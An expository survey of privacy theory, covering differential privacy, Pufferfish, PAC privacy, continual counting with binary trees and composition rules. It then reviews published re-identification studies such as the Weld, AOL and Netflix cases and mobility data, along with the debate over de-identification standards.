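In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter goal, that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that useful releases cannot meet this goal in general. In their example, exact heights are secret and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody knows only that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone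 reveals little, but combined with the averages it gives her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

The proof uses the same idea for other secrets. Suppose a hospital is about to publish its number of patients, and outsiders cannot predict the last digit. An insider knows that the digit is 7 and that a certain patient is on ward 4. The insider adds 4 and 7, drops the ten and writes down 1 in a note. Until the hospital publishes, the note is equally compatible with every ward from 0 to 9. Afterwards, anyone with the note can add the ten back, subtract 7 and get 4. The insider has used the unpredictable part of the release as a one-time pad, a random key that hides a message perfectly as long as nobody uses it twice.

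Noise does not necessarily prevent this. The insider cannot predict the exact noisy figures, but Dwork and Naor show how to prepare the note so that any answers close enough to the true ones produce the same key. The attack also needs little computation.

Dwork and Naor acknowledge that this attacker is "arguably contrived", since somebody who has seen the data must prepare the note. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against all side knowledge, but it doesn't show that real side knowledge is usually so helpful. They also explain that encryption avoids the problem because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the user of a public database and the attacker have the same access. A designer who wants a planner to use a percept without learning a certain fact from it is in the same position as the database's owner.

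### The smoker and the study

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, consider a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a certain man smokes may then raise his premium. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a leak, even though the insurer has learned something about him, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record.

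This rule is sensible for medical research, because the alternative would prevent studies from finding anything. But it lets a reasoner learn from differentially private releases how visible facts predict hidden ones, and then apply those patterns to people who never took part.

### When many records reveal the same fact

Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that no method can provide both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose. They were mainly concerned with correlated records. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, give the example of a contagious disease. If a hospital deletes one patient's record, the records of relatives who caught the disease still provide strong clues about that patient. If anyone could have infected anyone else, only an empty data set is sure to contain no trace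 of the patient. To hide that trace, a release would have to look almost the same with the full data as with no data, which would make it useless.

The definition does give some protection to groups. Changing c records one at a time takes c steps between neighbouring data sets, and each step changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε. The limit for the whole group is therefore

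(e^ε)^c = e^(εc)

If ε = 0.1 and a fact is visible in 100 records, differential privacy allows the odds someone assigns to that fact to change by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Someone who started with even odds could end up 99.995 per cent certain.

Dwork and Naor expect the limit to weaken in this way, because a statistical release is meant to reveal facts about large groups. The definition does not distinguish a pattern that researchers want to publish from a secret that affects many records.

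### Whose data caused the disclosure

Defenders of differential privacy reply that it was never meant to prevent every inference. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) makes this reply precise. In its example, Ada and her son Byron are considering whether to answer a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so both their answers contain information about her.

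Tschantz and colleagues distinguish between observing a value and setting it, as an experimenter would. They write do(D = d) for setting a record D to d while leaving everything that does not depend on it unchanged. For any record D and output o, differential privacy implies

P(o | do(D = d)) ≤ e^ε × P(o | do(D = d′))

This holds however the records are related. Changing what Ada reports does not affect what Byron reports, so the limit for her answer is e^ε. Changing her genes could change both answers, which raises the limit to e^(2ε). Observing her answer, unlike changing it, also changes the odds on Byron's. A limit of e^ε on what the output reveals about her answer therefore requires either that the records are independent or that the reasoner already knows all the others.

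A reasoner who knows every other record, whom researchers often call a "strong adversary", may learn less from a release than one who knows none. If 100 records all show the same fact, somebody who has seen 99 of them already knows it and can learn nothing more about it from the release, while somebody who has seen none can gain the full factor of 22,000.

The causal reading makes clear what the definition promises, and it suits someone deciding whether to answer a survey. Tschantz and colleagues cite Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets "from you", which differential privacy protects, and secrets "about you", which it may not. A designer who wants to hide a fact about the world has a secret of the second kind, and does not care which record reveals it.

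### Hiding whether a factory is running

Suppose a planner receives the daily number of vehicles on a road, and the designer wants to hide whether a nearby factory is running. Other traffic follows a bell curve with a mean of 5,000 vehicles a day and a standard deviation of 200. When the factory runs, it adds 100 lorries a day. Each vehicle passes once.

The designer adds Laplace noise, whose values become less likely by a constant factor with each step away from zero. Its scale is 1/ε, where ε is the privacy parameter for one vehicle. The table gives two reasoners' chances of guessing correctly whether the factory is running, starting from even odds. One knows only the usual traffic pattern, while the other has a roadside camera and knows exactly how many other vehicles passed.

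| ε for one vehicle | ε for the factory | Standard deviation of the noise | Knows the usual pattern | Has the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14 | 60% | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 141 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,414 | 52% | 52% |

At ε = 0.1, the released count hides any single vehicle well, but the reasoner with the camera is almost never wrong about the factory. The designer therefore has to choose the unit of privacy, which could be one vehicle, one company's vehicles or the state of the factory. Only the last choice makes ε limit what the count reveals about the fact the designer wants to hide.

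A factory also leaves traces in electricity use, heat, deliveries and the movements of its workers. If ten kinds of percept each have ε = 0.1 for the factory, with independent noise, together they have ε = 1. If the designer overlooks an eleventh, such as smoke in a photograph, the calculation does not cover it. An ordinary survey has a list of respondents, but there is no comparable list of everything a running factory affects.

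Noise that hides the factory also makes the count less useful. In the last row, a planner deciding whether to send a maintenance crew to the factory would be right only 52 per cent of the time, even with the camera. The same noise also affects tasks unrelated to the factory. A planner that has to determine whether traffic exceeds 4,000 vehicles would misjudge a day with 5,000 about 18 per cent of the time, but almost never with the noise in the third row. How much information a planner needs depends on its task, but it cannot use a fact more reliably than it can infer that fact from the percept and its other knowledge.

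### Pufferfish

Some privacy definitions start from the secret instead of a record. In Pufferfish, the designer lists pairs of secrets that a reasoner should not be able to distinguish, and a set of priors that the reasoner might hold. For every such pair s and s′, every prior θ and every output o, Bai and colleagues give the condition

P(o | s, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(o | s′, θ)

In the road example, s is "the factory is running" and s′ is "the factory is idle". The release can then change the odds between them by a factor of at most e^ε. The designer does not have to know how likely the reasoner thinks each case is, because each side of the condition takes one of them as given. But the priors must describe the traffic the reasoner expects in each case.

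If the designer protects only against reasoners who know the usual traffic pattern, ordinary variation in traffic provides some of the protection. The guarantee then excludes a reasoner with a roadside camera, and including that reasoner brings back the noise needed to hide 100 lorries in a known count. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) describes attribute privacy, a version of Pufferfish in which the secret can be a function of a whole column of data. This suits the factory better than protecting each vehicle, but it needs the same kind of assumption about what reasoners know. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) criticises Pufferfish because even a correct limit on the odds does not measure harm.

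Repeated releases can destroy the protection completely. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, adapted here to three machines, each machine is independently on or off with even odds. Each release shows, with equal probability, either whether the second and third machines each match the first or whether the number of machines that are on is odd or even. Neither output changes the odds for any single machine, so the leakage under Pufferfish is zero. But suppose one release shows that the second machine differs from the first and the third matches it. Then either the first and third are on, or only the second is. If another release shows that an even number are on, the reasoner knows that the first and third are on and the second is off. It takes three releases on average to get both kinds of output.

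Protecting more secrets does not fix this, since the example already protects every machine. Bai and colleagues prove that the privacy losses of Pufferfish releases add up predictably, and still do so after further processing, only if the releases also satisfy conditions like those of differential privacy. They therefore start with differentially private methods and calculate how much protection these give each secret, using estimates of how strongly the secret influences different records. A sick person may be much more likely to infect close family than acquaintances, so most of the risk comes from a few records. The factory is a harder case because its 100 lorries all depend on it equally.

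### Maximal leakage

Quantitative information flow is a field that measures how much the output of a program or device reveals about its secret inputs. One common measure compares a reasoner's best chance of guessing the secret before and after seeing the output, and this requires a specific prior. Maximal leakage removes that requirement by taking the worst case over all priors and over every property of the state that a reasoner might want to guess. For a finite set of possible states s and percepts o, it is

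L = log₂ Σ max P(o | s), taking the maximum over all states s and adding up over all percepts o

The percept can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 2^L. If the observation map is a fixed rule, 2^L is the number of different percepts it can produce. In the eight-room building, there are two possible wings, so revealing the occupant's wing can at most double the chance of guessing the room. The same limit applies to revealing only whether room 1 is occupied, although that percept carries less mutual information.

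Side knowledge gives the reasoner a different prior, and the limit holds for every prior. But the state s has to include everything that affects the percept except the map's random noise. In the road example, s must include the other traffic as well as the factory. An exact vehicle count has thousands of possible values, so the limit on its leakage is far too loose to protect a yes-or-no fact. The designer could define s as the state of the factory alone, but then P(o | s) depends on the other traffic, and the designer must again assume what the reasoner knows about that traffic.

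Like mutual information, maximal leakage is an average over outputs. If a percept reveals the occupied room one time in a thousand and is otherwise blank, the sum is 0.999 + 8 × 0.001 = 1.007, so almost nothing leaks by this measure.

### PAC privacy

Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, define privacy as the failure of a specified attack. The name stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The designer chooses what counts as success, such as naming the factory's state, and assumes that the reasoner knows the probability distribution of the data and how the release works. If p is the best chance of success without the release and q the best chance with it, then

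q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ I

where I is the mutual information between the data and the release, measured with natural logarithms. Xiao and Devadas give an example with 100 equally likely candidates and I = 1, in which the chance of picking the right one rises from 1 per cent to at most 36 per cent. To keep a yes-or-no guess at or below 60 per cent, starting from even odds, I must be no more than about 0.02.

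The designer can find a suitable amount of noise by simulation. The software draws many data sets from the assumed distribution, runs the release on each, measures how much the results vary and adds Gaussian noise to match. If a single number has variance v and the noise has variance w, I is at most ½ ln(1 + v/w). If the factory runs on half of all days, keeping I to 0.02 for the vehicle count requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1,000. That much noise protects against every inference from the count, but if whether the factory is running is the only secret, the designer needs no noise, because ordinary traffic already keeps the guess at 60 per cent.

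That last figure again assumes that the reasoner has no camera. Xiao and Devadas allow for side knowledge, but the designer has to specify it and recalculate both the starting chance and the mutual information. They also point out that a reasoner who knows less than the full distribution has a harder task, so assuming too much knowledge is safe. According to *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025), budgets for separate releases add up, although the total can greatly overstate the loss.

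A database system can set one part of a reasoner's prior instead of relying on a guess about it. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) describes a system that constructs many subsets of the records so that each record is in exactly half of them. If the system picks a subset at random, a reasoner who knows all the records starts with even odds on whether the subset includes any particular one. This can hide whether the system used somebody's record, but it does not create even odds on whether a factory is running, because if the records are vehicles, a random subset still contains about 50 of the factory's 100 lorries.

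## Privacy guarantees when observation never stops

Each daily noisy vehicle count gives a planner another chance to work out whether the nearby factory is running. Suppose the factory either runs all year or stands idle all year, and the noise in each count gives ε = 0.1 for the factory. The reasoner with the roadside camera guesses right 52 per cent of the time after one day and about 83 per cent of the time after 365, because the noise averages out over many days while the effect of the factory's 100 daily lorries remains.

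### How the losses add up

Composition is how the privacy losses of several releases add up. Henzinger and Safavi give the two standard rules in *Securing Dynamic Data*. Under basic composition, the epsilons add, so k releases with ε₀ each have a total of kε₀. The daily counts therefore have a total ε of 36.5 for a factory that does not change during the year.

Suppose somebody answers the same sensitive question ten times using randomised response at ε = ln 3, tossing new coins each time. Each answer can multiply an observer's odds on the true answer by 3, so ten answers can multiply them by 3¹⁰ = 59,049. An observer who initially gave the true answer a probability of 1 per cent could end at 99.8 per cent.

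The odds move that far only if all ten answers agree, and all ten are truthful in only about 6 per cent of runs. On average the true answer leads by five, which moves the odds by 3⁵ = 243. Advanced composition takes advantage of this partial cancelling. In exchange for a small allowance δ′, it gives a total of

ε = kε₀(e^ε₀ − 1) + ε₀√(2k ln(1/δ′))

When ε₀ is small, the second term is larger than the first until k is large, and it grows only with the square root of k. With δ′ set to one in a million, the factory's total for the year falls from 36.5 to 13.9. The rule does not help with the ten survey answers, because at ε₀ = ln 3 its first term alone is 22, twice the total from basic composition.

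Under either rule, publishing many separate readings of a lasting fact requires too much noise for the readings to be useful. Suppose a sensor reports every minute whether a room is occupied, and its designer wants a total ε of 1 for the year. Basic composition allows each reading an ε of 1/525,600, which requires Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 743,000. Advanced composition with the same δ′ reduces that to about 5,600, still far too much for a value that is either 0 or 1. The designer has to protect less than the whole year or publish something other than separate readings.

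### One event, one window or one user

Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, and Chan, Shi and Song (2010) independently studied continual observation, in which a mechanism receives a stream x₁, x₂, …, x_T and publishes a new output at each step. The definition of differential privacy applies to the whole sequence of outputs, and the guarantee depends on which streams count as neighbours.

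Under event-level protection, neighbouring streams differ at a single step. Dwork and colleagues had in mind a website where people checked their symptoms during the 2009 flu pandemic, and most visitors would use it once. User-level protection covers services that the same person uses many times, such as a search engine, by letting neighbouring streams differ at every step that involves that person.

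A designer can also protect a window of time, such as any ten consecutive minutes. As with groups of records, a mechanism with ε for one event has at most wε for a window of w events. If each minute's reading has ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for ten minutes and 14.4 for a full day. The release can therefore hide whether somebody was in the room at a particular minute but still make it obvious that somebody lives there.

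Even a single visit may be more than one event. If a door sensor records both entries and exits, erasing a visit usually changes the stream at two steps, which raises the limit to 2ε.

### Counting with a tree

Continual counting is the basic problem in this field. At each of T steps, an event either happens (1) or doesn't (0), and the mechanism must publish the number of events so far. There are two obvious ways to provide event-level protection. The mechanism can add fresh noise to every total, but an early event is part of every later total, so the privacy budget has to cover up to T releases. It can instead add noise to each 0 or 1 and publish the sum of the noisy values. Each event then affects only one noisy value, but the total after a million steps contains a million noise terms.

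The binary-tree counter is a compromise between these designs. Suppose there are eight steps, with events 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.

1. The counter divides the steps into blocks of one, two, four and eight. The pairs are steps 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, and the blocks of four are steps 1–4 and 5–8.
2. When a block ends, the counter adds up its events, adds Laplace noise and stores the result. After step 4 it does this for step 4 alone, for steps 3–4 and for steps 1–4.
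3. To publish a total, it adds the fewest stored blocks that cover all the steps so far. After step 7 these are steps 1–4, steps 5–6 and step 7, whose true counts are 3, 1 and 1.
4. It reuses the stored values in later totals and never draws new noise for the same block.

The event at step 3 belongs to four blocks: step 3, steps 3–4, steps 1–4 and steps 1–8. If the stored value for each block is ε/4-differentially private, basic composition gives ε-differential privacy for the event. Every published total is calculated from the stored values, so publishing it adds no privacy loss.

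For 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, blocks come in 21 sizes. Each event affects one block of each size, so the Laplace noise in each block has a scale of 21/ε and a standard deviation of √2 × 21/ε. A total needs at most 20 blocks, so its noise has a standard deviation of at most √(2 × 20) × 21/ε, or about 133/ε.

| Design | Scale of each piece of noise | Most pieces in one total | Worst standard deviation |
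|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noise on every total | 1,048,576/ε | 1 | About 1.5 million/ε |
| Noise on each increment | 1/ε | 1,048,576 | 1,448/ε |
| Binary tree | 21/ε | 20 | 133/ε |
| One total, published once | 1/ε | 1 | 1.4/ε |

At ε = 1, an error of 133 hardly matters for a total of 500,000, but the tree's noise makes the early totals useless. After three steps, the count is at most 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 42. Adding noise to each increment separately is more accurate for the first 440 steps.

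The tree's guarantee also assumes that nobody sees the stored data. Dwork and colleagues therefore designed their version to keep its internal count noisy as well, so that a single intrusion, such as a subpoena, does not break the guarantee. They call this property pan-privacy. Protecting against repeated intrusions makes the count much less accurate. They prove that a counter that tolerates n intrusions must have an error of at least about √n, which is about 1,000 if an intrusion follows each of the million steps.

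### What no counter can avoid

Dwork and colleagues proved that the error of any event-level private counter must grow at least in proportion to log T. The tree's largest error over the whole run grows with log² T, and for sixteen years nobody knew whether another design's error could grow more slowly. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) prove in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* that none can. For fixed ε below 1, the largest error must grow with at least log² T when δ = 0, and with at least log^(3/2) T when δ is a small positive constant. The tree achieves both rates, using Laplace noise in the first case and Gaussian noise in the second.

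The argument for δ = 0 turns an accurate counter into an attack. The attacker hides a burst of changed events somewhere in the stream, then searches down the tree for it, using the published counts to choose a branch at each level. If the noise were too small, the search would find the right place more often than differential privacy allows. The proof works even if the counter sees the entire stream before it publishes anything, so the need for noise comes from publishing every total rather than from having to publish each one before the next event arrives.

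The largest error grows slowly, roughly quadrupling when the run lengthens from a million steps to about a trillion. Answering some other questions continually requires much larger errors. Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, consider a health agency whose records show which of d conditions each person has. After every new record, the agency wants to publish the number of cases of the most common condition. Publishing this number once requires an error of only about 1/ε. Publishing it continually, when d is large, requires an error that grows roughly with the cube root of the number of records, T, or with the square root if δ = 0. For a million records, these are about 100 and 1,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. Continually naming the most common condition requires errors of about the same size.

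To prove this, Jain and colleagues show that an attacker can recover every condition's count from the continual answers. After the real records, the attacker adds enough invented ones to put the first condition in the lead, so the published maximum reveals that condition's real count. The attacker then evens up the number of invented cases across conditions, puts the second condition in the lead, and continues through the list. Earlier work had shown how much noise it takes to protect all d counts together, so the continual release needs at least that much.

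The bound is for the worst-case stream. In practice the leading condition seldom changes, so an agency can do better by recalculating the answer only occasionally. Dwork and colleagues generalise this idea to any quantity that changes substantially only a few times. Their method repeats the previous answer until a noisy comparison indicates that it is too inaccurate, and halts if it needs more updates than planned.

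Alarms can be provided with even less privacy loss. With the sparse vector technique, which Henzinger and Safavi describe for a fixed data set, an analyst can repeatedly ask whether a count exceeds a threshold. The mechanism draws one piece of noise at the start and uses it in every comparison, together with fresh noise each time. It can answer "no" any number of times for a total privacy loss of ε, and stops testing after the first "yes". Analysing the same answers one by one would give a total proportional to their number. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. A planner that only needs to know when a corridor becomes overcrowded can therefore receive answers with far less noise than one that receives the head count every minute.

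### Spreading the noise more evenly

The tree grows at the best possible rate, but that leaves room to improve the constant. Researchers do this by writing the counting problem as a matrix. Let A be the T × T matrix with ones on and below the diagonal, so that Ax lists all the running totals of the stream x. As *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* (2023) explains, a factorisation mechanism splits A into a product LR and publishes

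L(Rx + z)

where z is the noise. R determines which sums receive noise, and L combines the noisy sums into totals. If R does nothing, the noise goes on each increment. If L does nothing, it goes on each total. In the tree, R calculates the blocks and L adds up the ones it needs. The entries of R determine how much one event can change the noisy sums, and so how much noise they need, while the entries of L determine how much of that noise reaches each total.

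The entries need not be 0 or 1. Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2022) give an explicit factorisation for counting and work out its error with exact constants. Their factorisation uses the same matrix for L and R, a square root of A whose entries are 1 on the diagonal, then 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on moving away from it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise that would protect one total published once. For 2²⁰ steps, the worst standard deviation is about 20σ for a tree with Gaussian noise and about 5.5σ for the square root. Henzinger, Kalinin and Upadhyay (2025) sharpen the bounds in *Normalized Square Root*.

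Setting δ = 0 rules out Gaussian noise. For this case, *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (Arkhipov and Kalinin, 2026) gives factorisations with better constants than the best previous trees and shows that they run efficiently. It also proves that if a factorisation's entries are all 0 or 1, the squared error must grow at least as fast as log³ T, as it does for the ordinary tree. *Costs of Arbitrary Real Matrix Factorizations for Pure-DP Continual Counting* (2026) studies factorisations with arbitrary real entries, but its lower bound does not apply to every possible mechanism.

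### Observers who change what they observe

The basic definition compares two streams that were fixed before the mechanism started. An agent that acts on what it observes breaks this assumption. If a noisy head count sends a cleaning robot into the kitchen, people may leave, and the next count depends on the last one.

Researchers model such adaptive streams as a game. At each step, an adversary who has seen all the outputs so far proposes two versions of the next record. A referee holds a secret bit and always passes the mechanism the version that matches it. The two streams must remain neighbours, so under event-level protection they may differ in only one record. The mechanism is private if its outputs are almost equally likely under either value of the bit.

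With δ = 0, this extra freedom doesn't help the adversary. Each sequence of outputs leads the adversary to one pair of streams, and the limit of e^ε already holds for that sequence and that pair. The tree with Laplace noise is therefore safe with an agent that acts. When δ is above zero, the guarantee can fail completely. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan, 2024) describes a mechanism that first publishes a random number between 1 and 1/δ, and then publishes the entire data set if the next query is that number. An adversary who chose the query in advance would succeed with probability δ, while one who reads the first output before choosing succeeds every time.

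An agent usually receives several streams at once, and what it learns from one can influence what it does to another. Henzinger and colleagues prove that basic and advanced composition still hold when an adversary switches back and forth between continual mechanisms, provided each mechanism is private against adaptive adversaries and the designer fixes the privacy parameters in advance.

A third rule, parallel composition, does not always hold. Ordinarily, if several schools each publish statistics about their own pupils, the total ε for a pupil is the largest of the schools' values, not their sum. Henzinger and colleagues show that this still holds for continual mechanisms with δ = 0 but can fail when δ is positive. For example, if each mechanism has a one-in-a-million chance of signalling that it is broken and then publishing everything it receives, an adversary who can start a million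 of them has a 63 per cent chance of finding a broken one, and can then send the sensitive record to it.

### When the budget runs out

A designer rarely knows at the start how many percepts an agent will need or how accurate each should be. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers et al., 2016) introduced two ways to track privacy loss as releases accumulate. A privacy odometer reports the total loss so far. A privacy filter checks before each release whether it would exceed a fixed budget, and halts if so. With a budget of ε = 1 for the factory and 0.1 for each daily count, a filter would allow ten days of counts.

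*DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for tracking privacy loss in programs, points out that under basic composition, choosing each ε in light of earlier results does not weaken the overall guarantee. Advanced composition relies on outputs that reveal more than expected being partly offset by outputs that reveal less, and an analyst who can change the next ε after each output can interfere with that. Filters for advanced composition therefore have slightly worse constants. Henzinger and colleagues extend filters to continual mechanisms that run at the same time.

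Once the privacy budget is used up, the safest choice is to stop releasing new observations. The agent can keep using what it has already received, since further calculation on it adds no privacy loss, but that information gets older. A planner that last received a traffic count in January may be of little use in June.

The system can also delete old records. If each record is deleted after seven daily releases with ε = 0.1, its total ε never exceeds 0.7, however long the system runs. Bairaktari and colleagues point to related work on totals that give events less weight as they age. But deletion does not recall earlier outputs, which the reasoner may have saved, and it does little to protect a fact that keeps producing new records. For example, a factory that runs all year sends out another 100 lorries the day after the system deletes its old records, and those lorries create new ones.

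Otherwise the designer has to weaken the guarantee. Bairaktari and colleagues mention one method, privacy expiration, in which the protection of each event declines gradually as the event gets older. This suits locations better than diagnoses, because a person's location is often less sensitive a year later. Many designers would find it simpler to renew the privacy budget every month. With ε = 1 a month, an event within a single month keeps that protection, but a fact that lasts all year has ε = 12, which allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of up to about 163,000.

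## Attacks on released records, redacted pages and blurred images

Many organisations delete the names from records, or cover part of a page or picture, and then release the rest without adding noise. They hope that nobody can work out what is missing. Since the 1990s, researchers and journalists have tested on real releases whether it can be worked out.

In the best-known attack, Latanya Sweeney found the record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, among insurance claims for 135,000 patients. The state's Group Insurance Commission had released the claims without names or addresses, but each record still gave the patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and used it to identify Weld's record, because it gave the same three facts alongside each voter's name.

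Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, explains why such matches are common. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, so with two sexes and 100 years of birth dates there were 5 × 2 × 36,500 = 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. If the voters were spread evenly over the combinations, about 86 per cent of them would share theirs with no other voter. Sweeney estimated from national census figures that 87 per cent of Americans had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The figure was 53 per cent with town in place of ZIP code, and 18 per cent with county.

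Later estimates are lower. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated 63 per cent from the 2000 census. Barth-Jones (2016), in *Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy*, also lists 28 per cent, from later work by Sweeney.

Even a unique combination can lead to the wrong name. Barth-Jones (2012) re-examined the Weld case in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, and the privacy association IAPP (2012) reports that his main objection was to "the myth of the perfect population register". A voter list omits unregistered people, so a medical record that matches exactly one voter may belong to someone else. Suppose Cambridge had 45,000 unregistered residents, spread over the combinations in the same way as registered voters and just as likely to need a doctor. About one in nine of the records that matched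 a single voter would then belong to an unregistered person. This is a serious problem for an attacker who must be certain, but matters little to an employer or a journalist who can check a likely name by other means.

Washington State sold records of nearly every hospital stay, without names, for $50. For *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), Sweeney collected 81 cases from local news stories that contained the word "hospitalized", many of which named the patient and described the accident or assault. In 35 cases (43 per cent), exactly one hospital record fitted the story, and a reporter verified matches by contacting patients. The figure applies to people whose injuries made the news, but employers and lenders often know the same kind of facts about people whose injuries didn't.

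### Search histories and film ratings

In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of more than 650,000 users. It replaced each user's name with a code number but left in any names that appeared in the searches themselves. Each user's code stayed the same throughout, so anyone could read all of one person's searches together, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from hers. According to El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, she had searched for the name of her town and even for her own name.

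In the same year, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each record listed only films, ratings and dates. Netflix assured subscribers that they probably couldn't find even their own records, because it had released only a sample and had altered some of the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested this by picking records at random and giving a program a few facts from each, some of them inaccurate. The program scored every record against those facts, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It named the best match only if its score was well above the second-best score.

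| What the attacker knows about a subscriber | Share of records identified |
|---|---|
| Two ratings, with dates correct to within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings, two of which may be wrong, with dates correct to within 14 days | 99% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, two of which may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

Sampling gave little protection. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and reran the program, it usually detected that the record was missing, so an attacker would seldom mistake a stranger for the target. The alterations were also slight. The researchers found the records of two acquaintances. At most 1 of 306 ratings had been altered in one record, and at most 5 of 229 in the other.

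These percentages apply when the attacker already has the facts. To show where an attacker might get them, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database. They found two very strong matches, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than 2 standard deviations. Nobody confirmed the two matches, and the researchers call them a proof of concept that doesn't indicate how many users an attacker could find. They also inferred one man's politics from his ratings of political documentaries. That inference is much weaker than the match, since people also watch films they disagree with.

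### Why a few facts are enough

Picking one record out of 480,189 takes about 19 bits. If 1 per cent of subscribers rated a film, knowing that someone rated it supplies 6.6 bits. Knowing the date of the rating to within three days narrows six years to one week and adds up to 8.3 bits. Two such films with their dates would give nearly 30 bits if the facts were independent and the dates evenly spread. In practice, tastes overlap and people rate several films in one sitting, so two ratings are sometimes too few to identify a record.

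Narayanan and Shmatikov prove a more general result, which a simplified version can illustrate. Suppose that no other record agrees with more than a share s of the entries in the target's record. If the attacker knows m of those entries, chosen at random, any particular wrong record fits them all with probability at most about s^m. Among N records, the expected number of wrong ones that fit is therefore at most

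N × s^m

With 480,189 records and s = 1/2, the attacker needs 26 facts to bring this below 1 in 100, but only eight if s = 1/10. Data is sparse when each record fills in only a few of many possible entries, so two records seldom have much in common and s is small. Film ratings, purchases and search histories are all sparse. Most Netflix subscribers had no near neighbour in the data, even when Narayanan and Shmatikov compared only which films people had rated and ignored the scores and dates.

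The formula also shows why a bigger data set gives people little protection. If s = 1/10, an attacker needs only one more fact when there are ten times as many records. Coarsening protects people only by making their records more alike, and rounding a date to the nearest fortnight does little to make a record resemble others when its list of films is already unusual.

Records of people's movements are sparse too. The best-known result, by de Montjoye and colleagues in 2013 and cited in *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, is that four points, each a place and a time, distinguish the vast majority of people in a set of phone records. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of the people studied in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, and that further points raised this only to about 80 per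 cent. The study covered only people who used their phones often, a group that made up 37 per cent of mobile users in Shenzhen, compared with 80 per cent in the United States. People who make few calls leave fewer points to match. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* extends the result to whole countries, using a statistical model of how often, when and where people use their phones.

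These studies count people whose records are unique, but to identify someone, an attacker still has to learn the four points. A photograph sometimes reveals one. New York released taxi journey records with the cabs' identification numbers poorly disguised, and researchers recovered the numbers. Press photographs of celebrities with taxis often show the cab's number, so anyone with such a picture could look up the journey.

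*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) addresses the defence that a match in a partial data set might be a coincidence. Its statistical model learns from the available records how personal characteristics occur together, then estimates the probability that a person's combination is unique in the whole population. The model estimates that 15 demographic characteristics would correctly re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any data set. The attacker needs to know all 15, and someone who gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently, would get the full set right only 46 per cent of the time. A program that tolerates a few errors, like the one for the Netflix data, would do better.

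Even excellent side knowledge may not help when records have few distinguishing features. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* describes a program that predicts people's visible traits from photographs and looks for genomes that fit. The program seldom ranked the right genome first. Giving it the people's actual traits improved the results only slightly because the traits are too common, so predicting them more accurately would hardly help.

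### The case for de-identification

El Emam and colleagues searched for every published attack that had re-identified somebody, leaving out genetic data, and found 14. Eleven gave enough detail to calculate a success rate, which averaged 26 per cent overall and 34 per cent for those on health data. But only two of the 14 attacks were on data whose owner had followed a recognised standard for removing identifying details. One of those two was on health data, and it correctly identified 2 people out of 15,000, or 0.013 per cent.

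The standard in that case was Safe Harbor, part of the US health privacy rules known as HIPAA. It requires removing 18 kinds of detail, including names, all dates except the year, and any area smaller than a state, apart from the first three digits of a ZIP code where they cover more than 20,000 people. It also puts everyone aged 90 or over in a single group. In the smallest permitted area, about 110 people on average would share each combination of sex and year of birth, so Sweeney's method would have been nearly useless. The Massachusetts, AOL and Netflix releases all fell short of this standard, so El Emam and colleagues argue that they show only that poorly de-identified data are vulnerable.

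This argument is weak for Netflix. El Emam and colleagues point out that the data contained dates, which Safe Harbor forbids, but Narayanan and Shmatikov could identify most subscribers without any dates, as the last row of the table shows. A rule that lists forbidden columns works for short records made up of a few common facts. It protects long records much less, because almost any handful of their entries can identify somebody.

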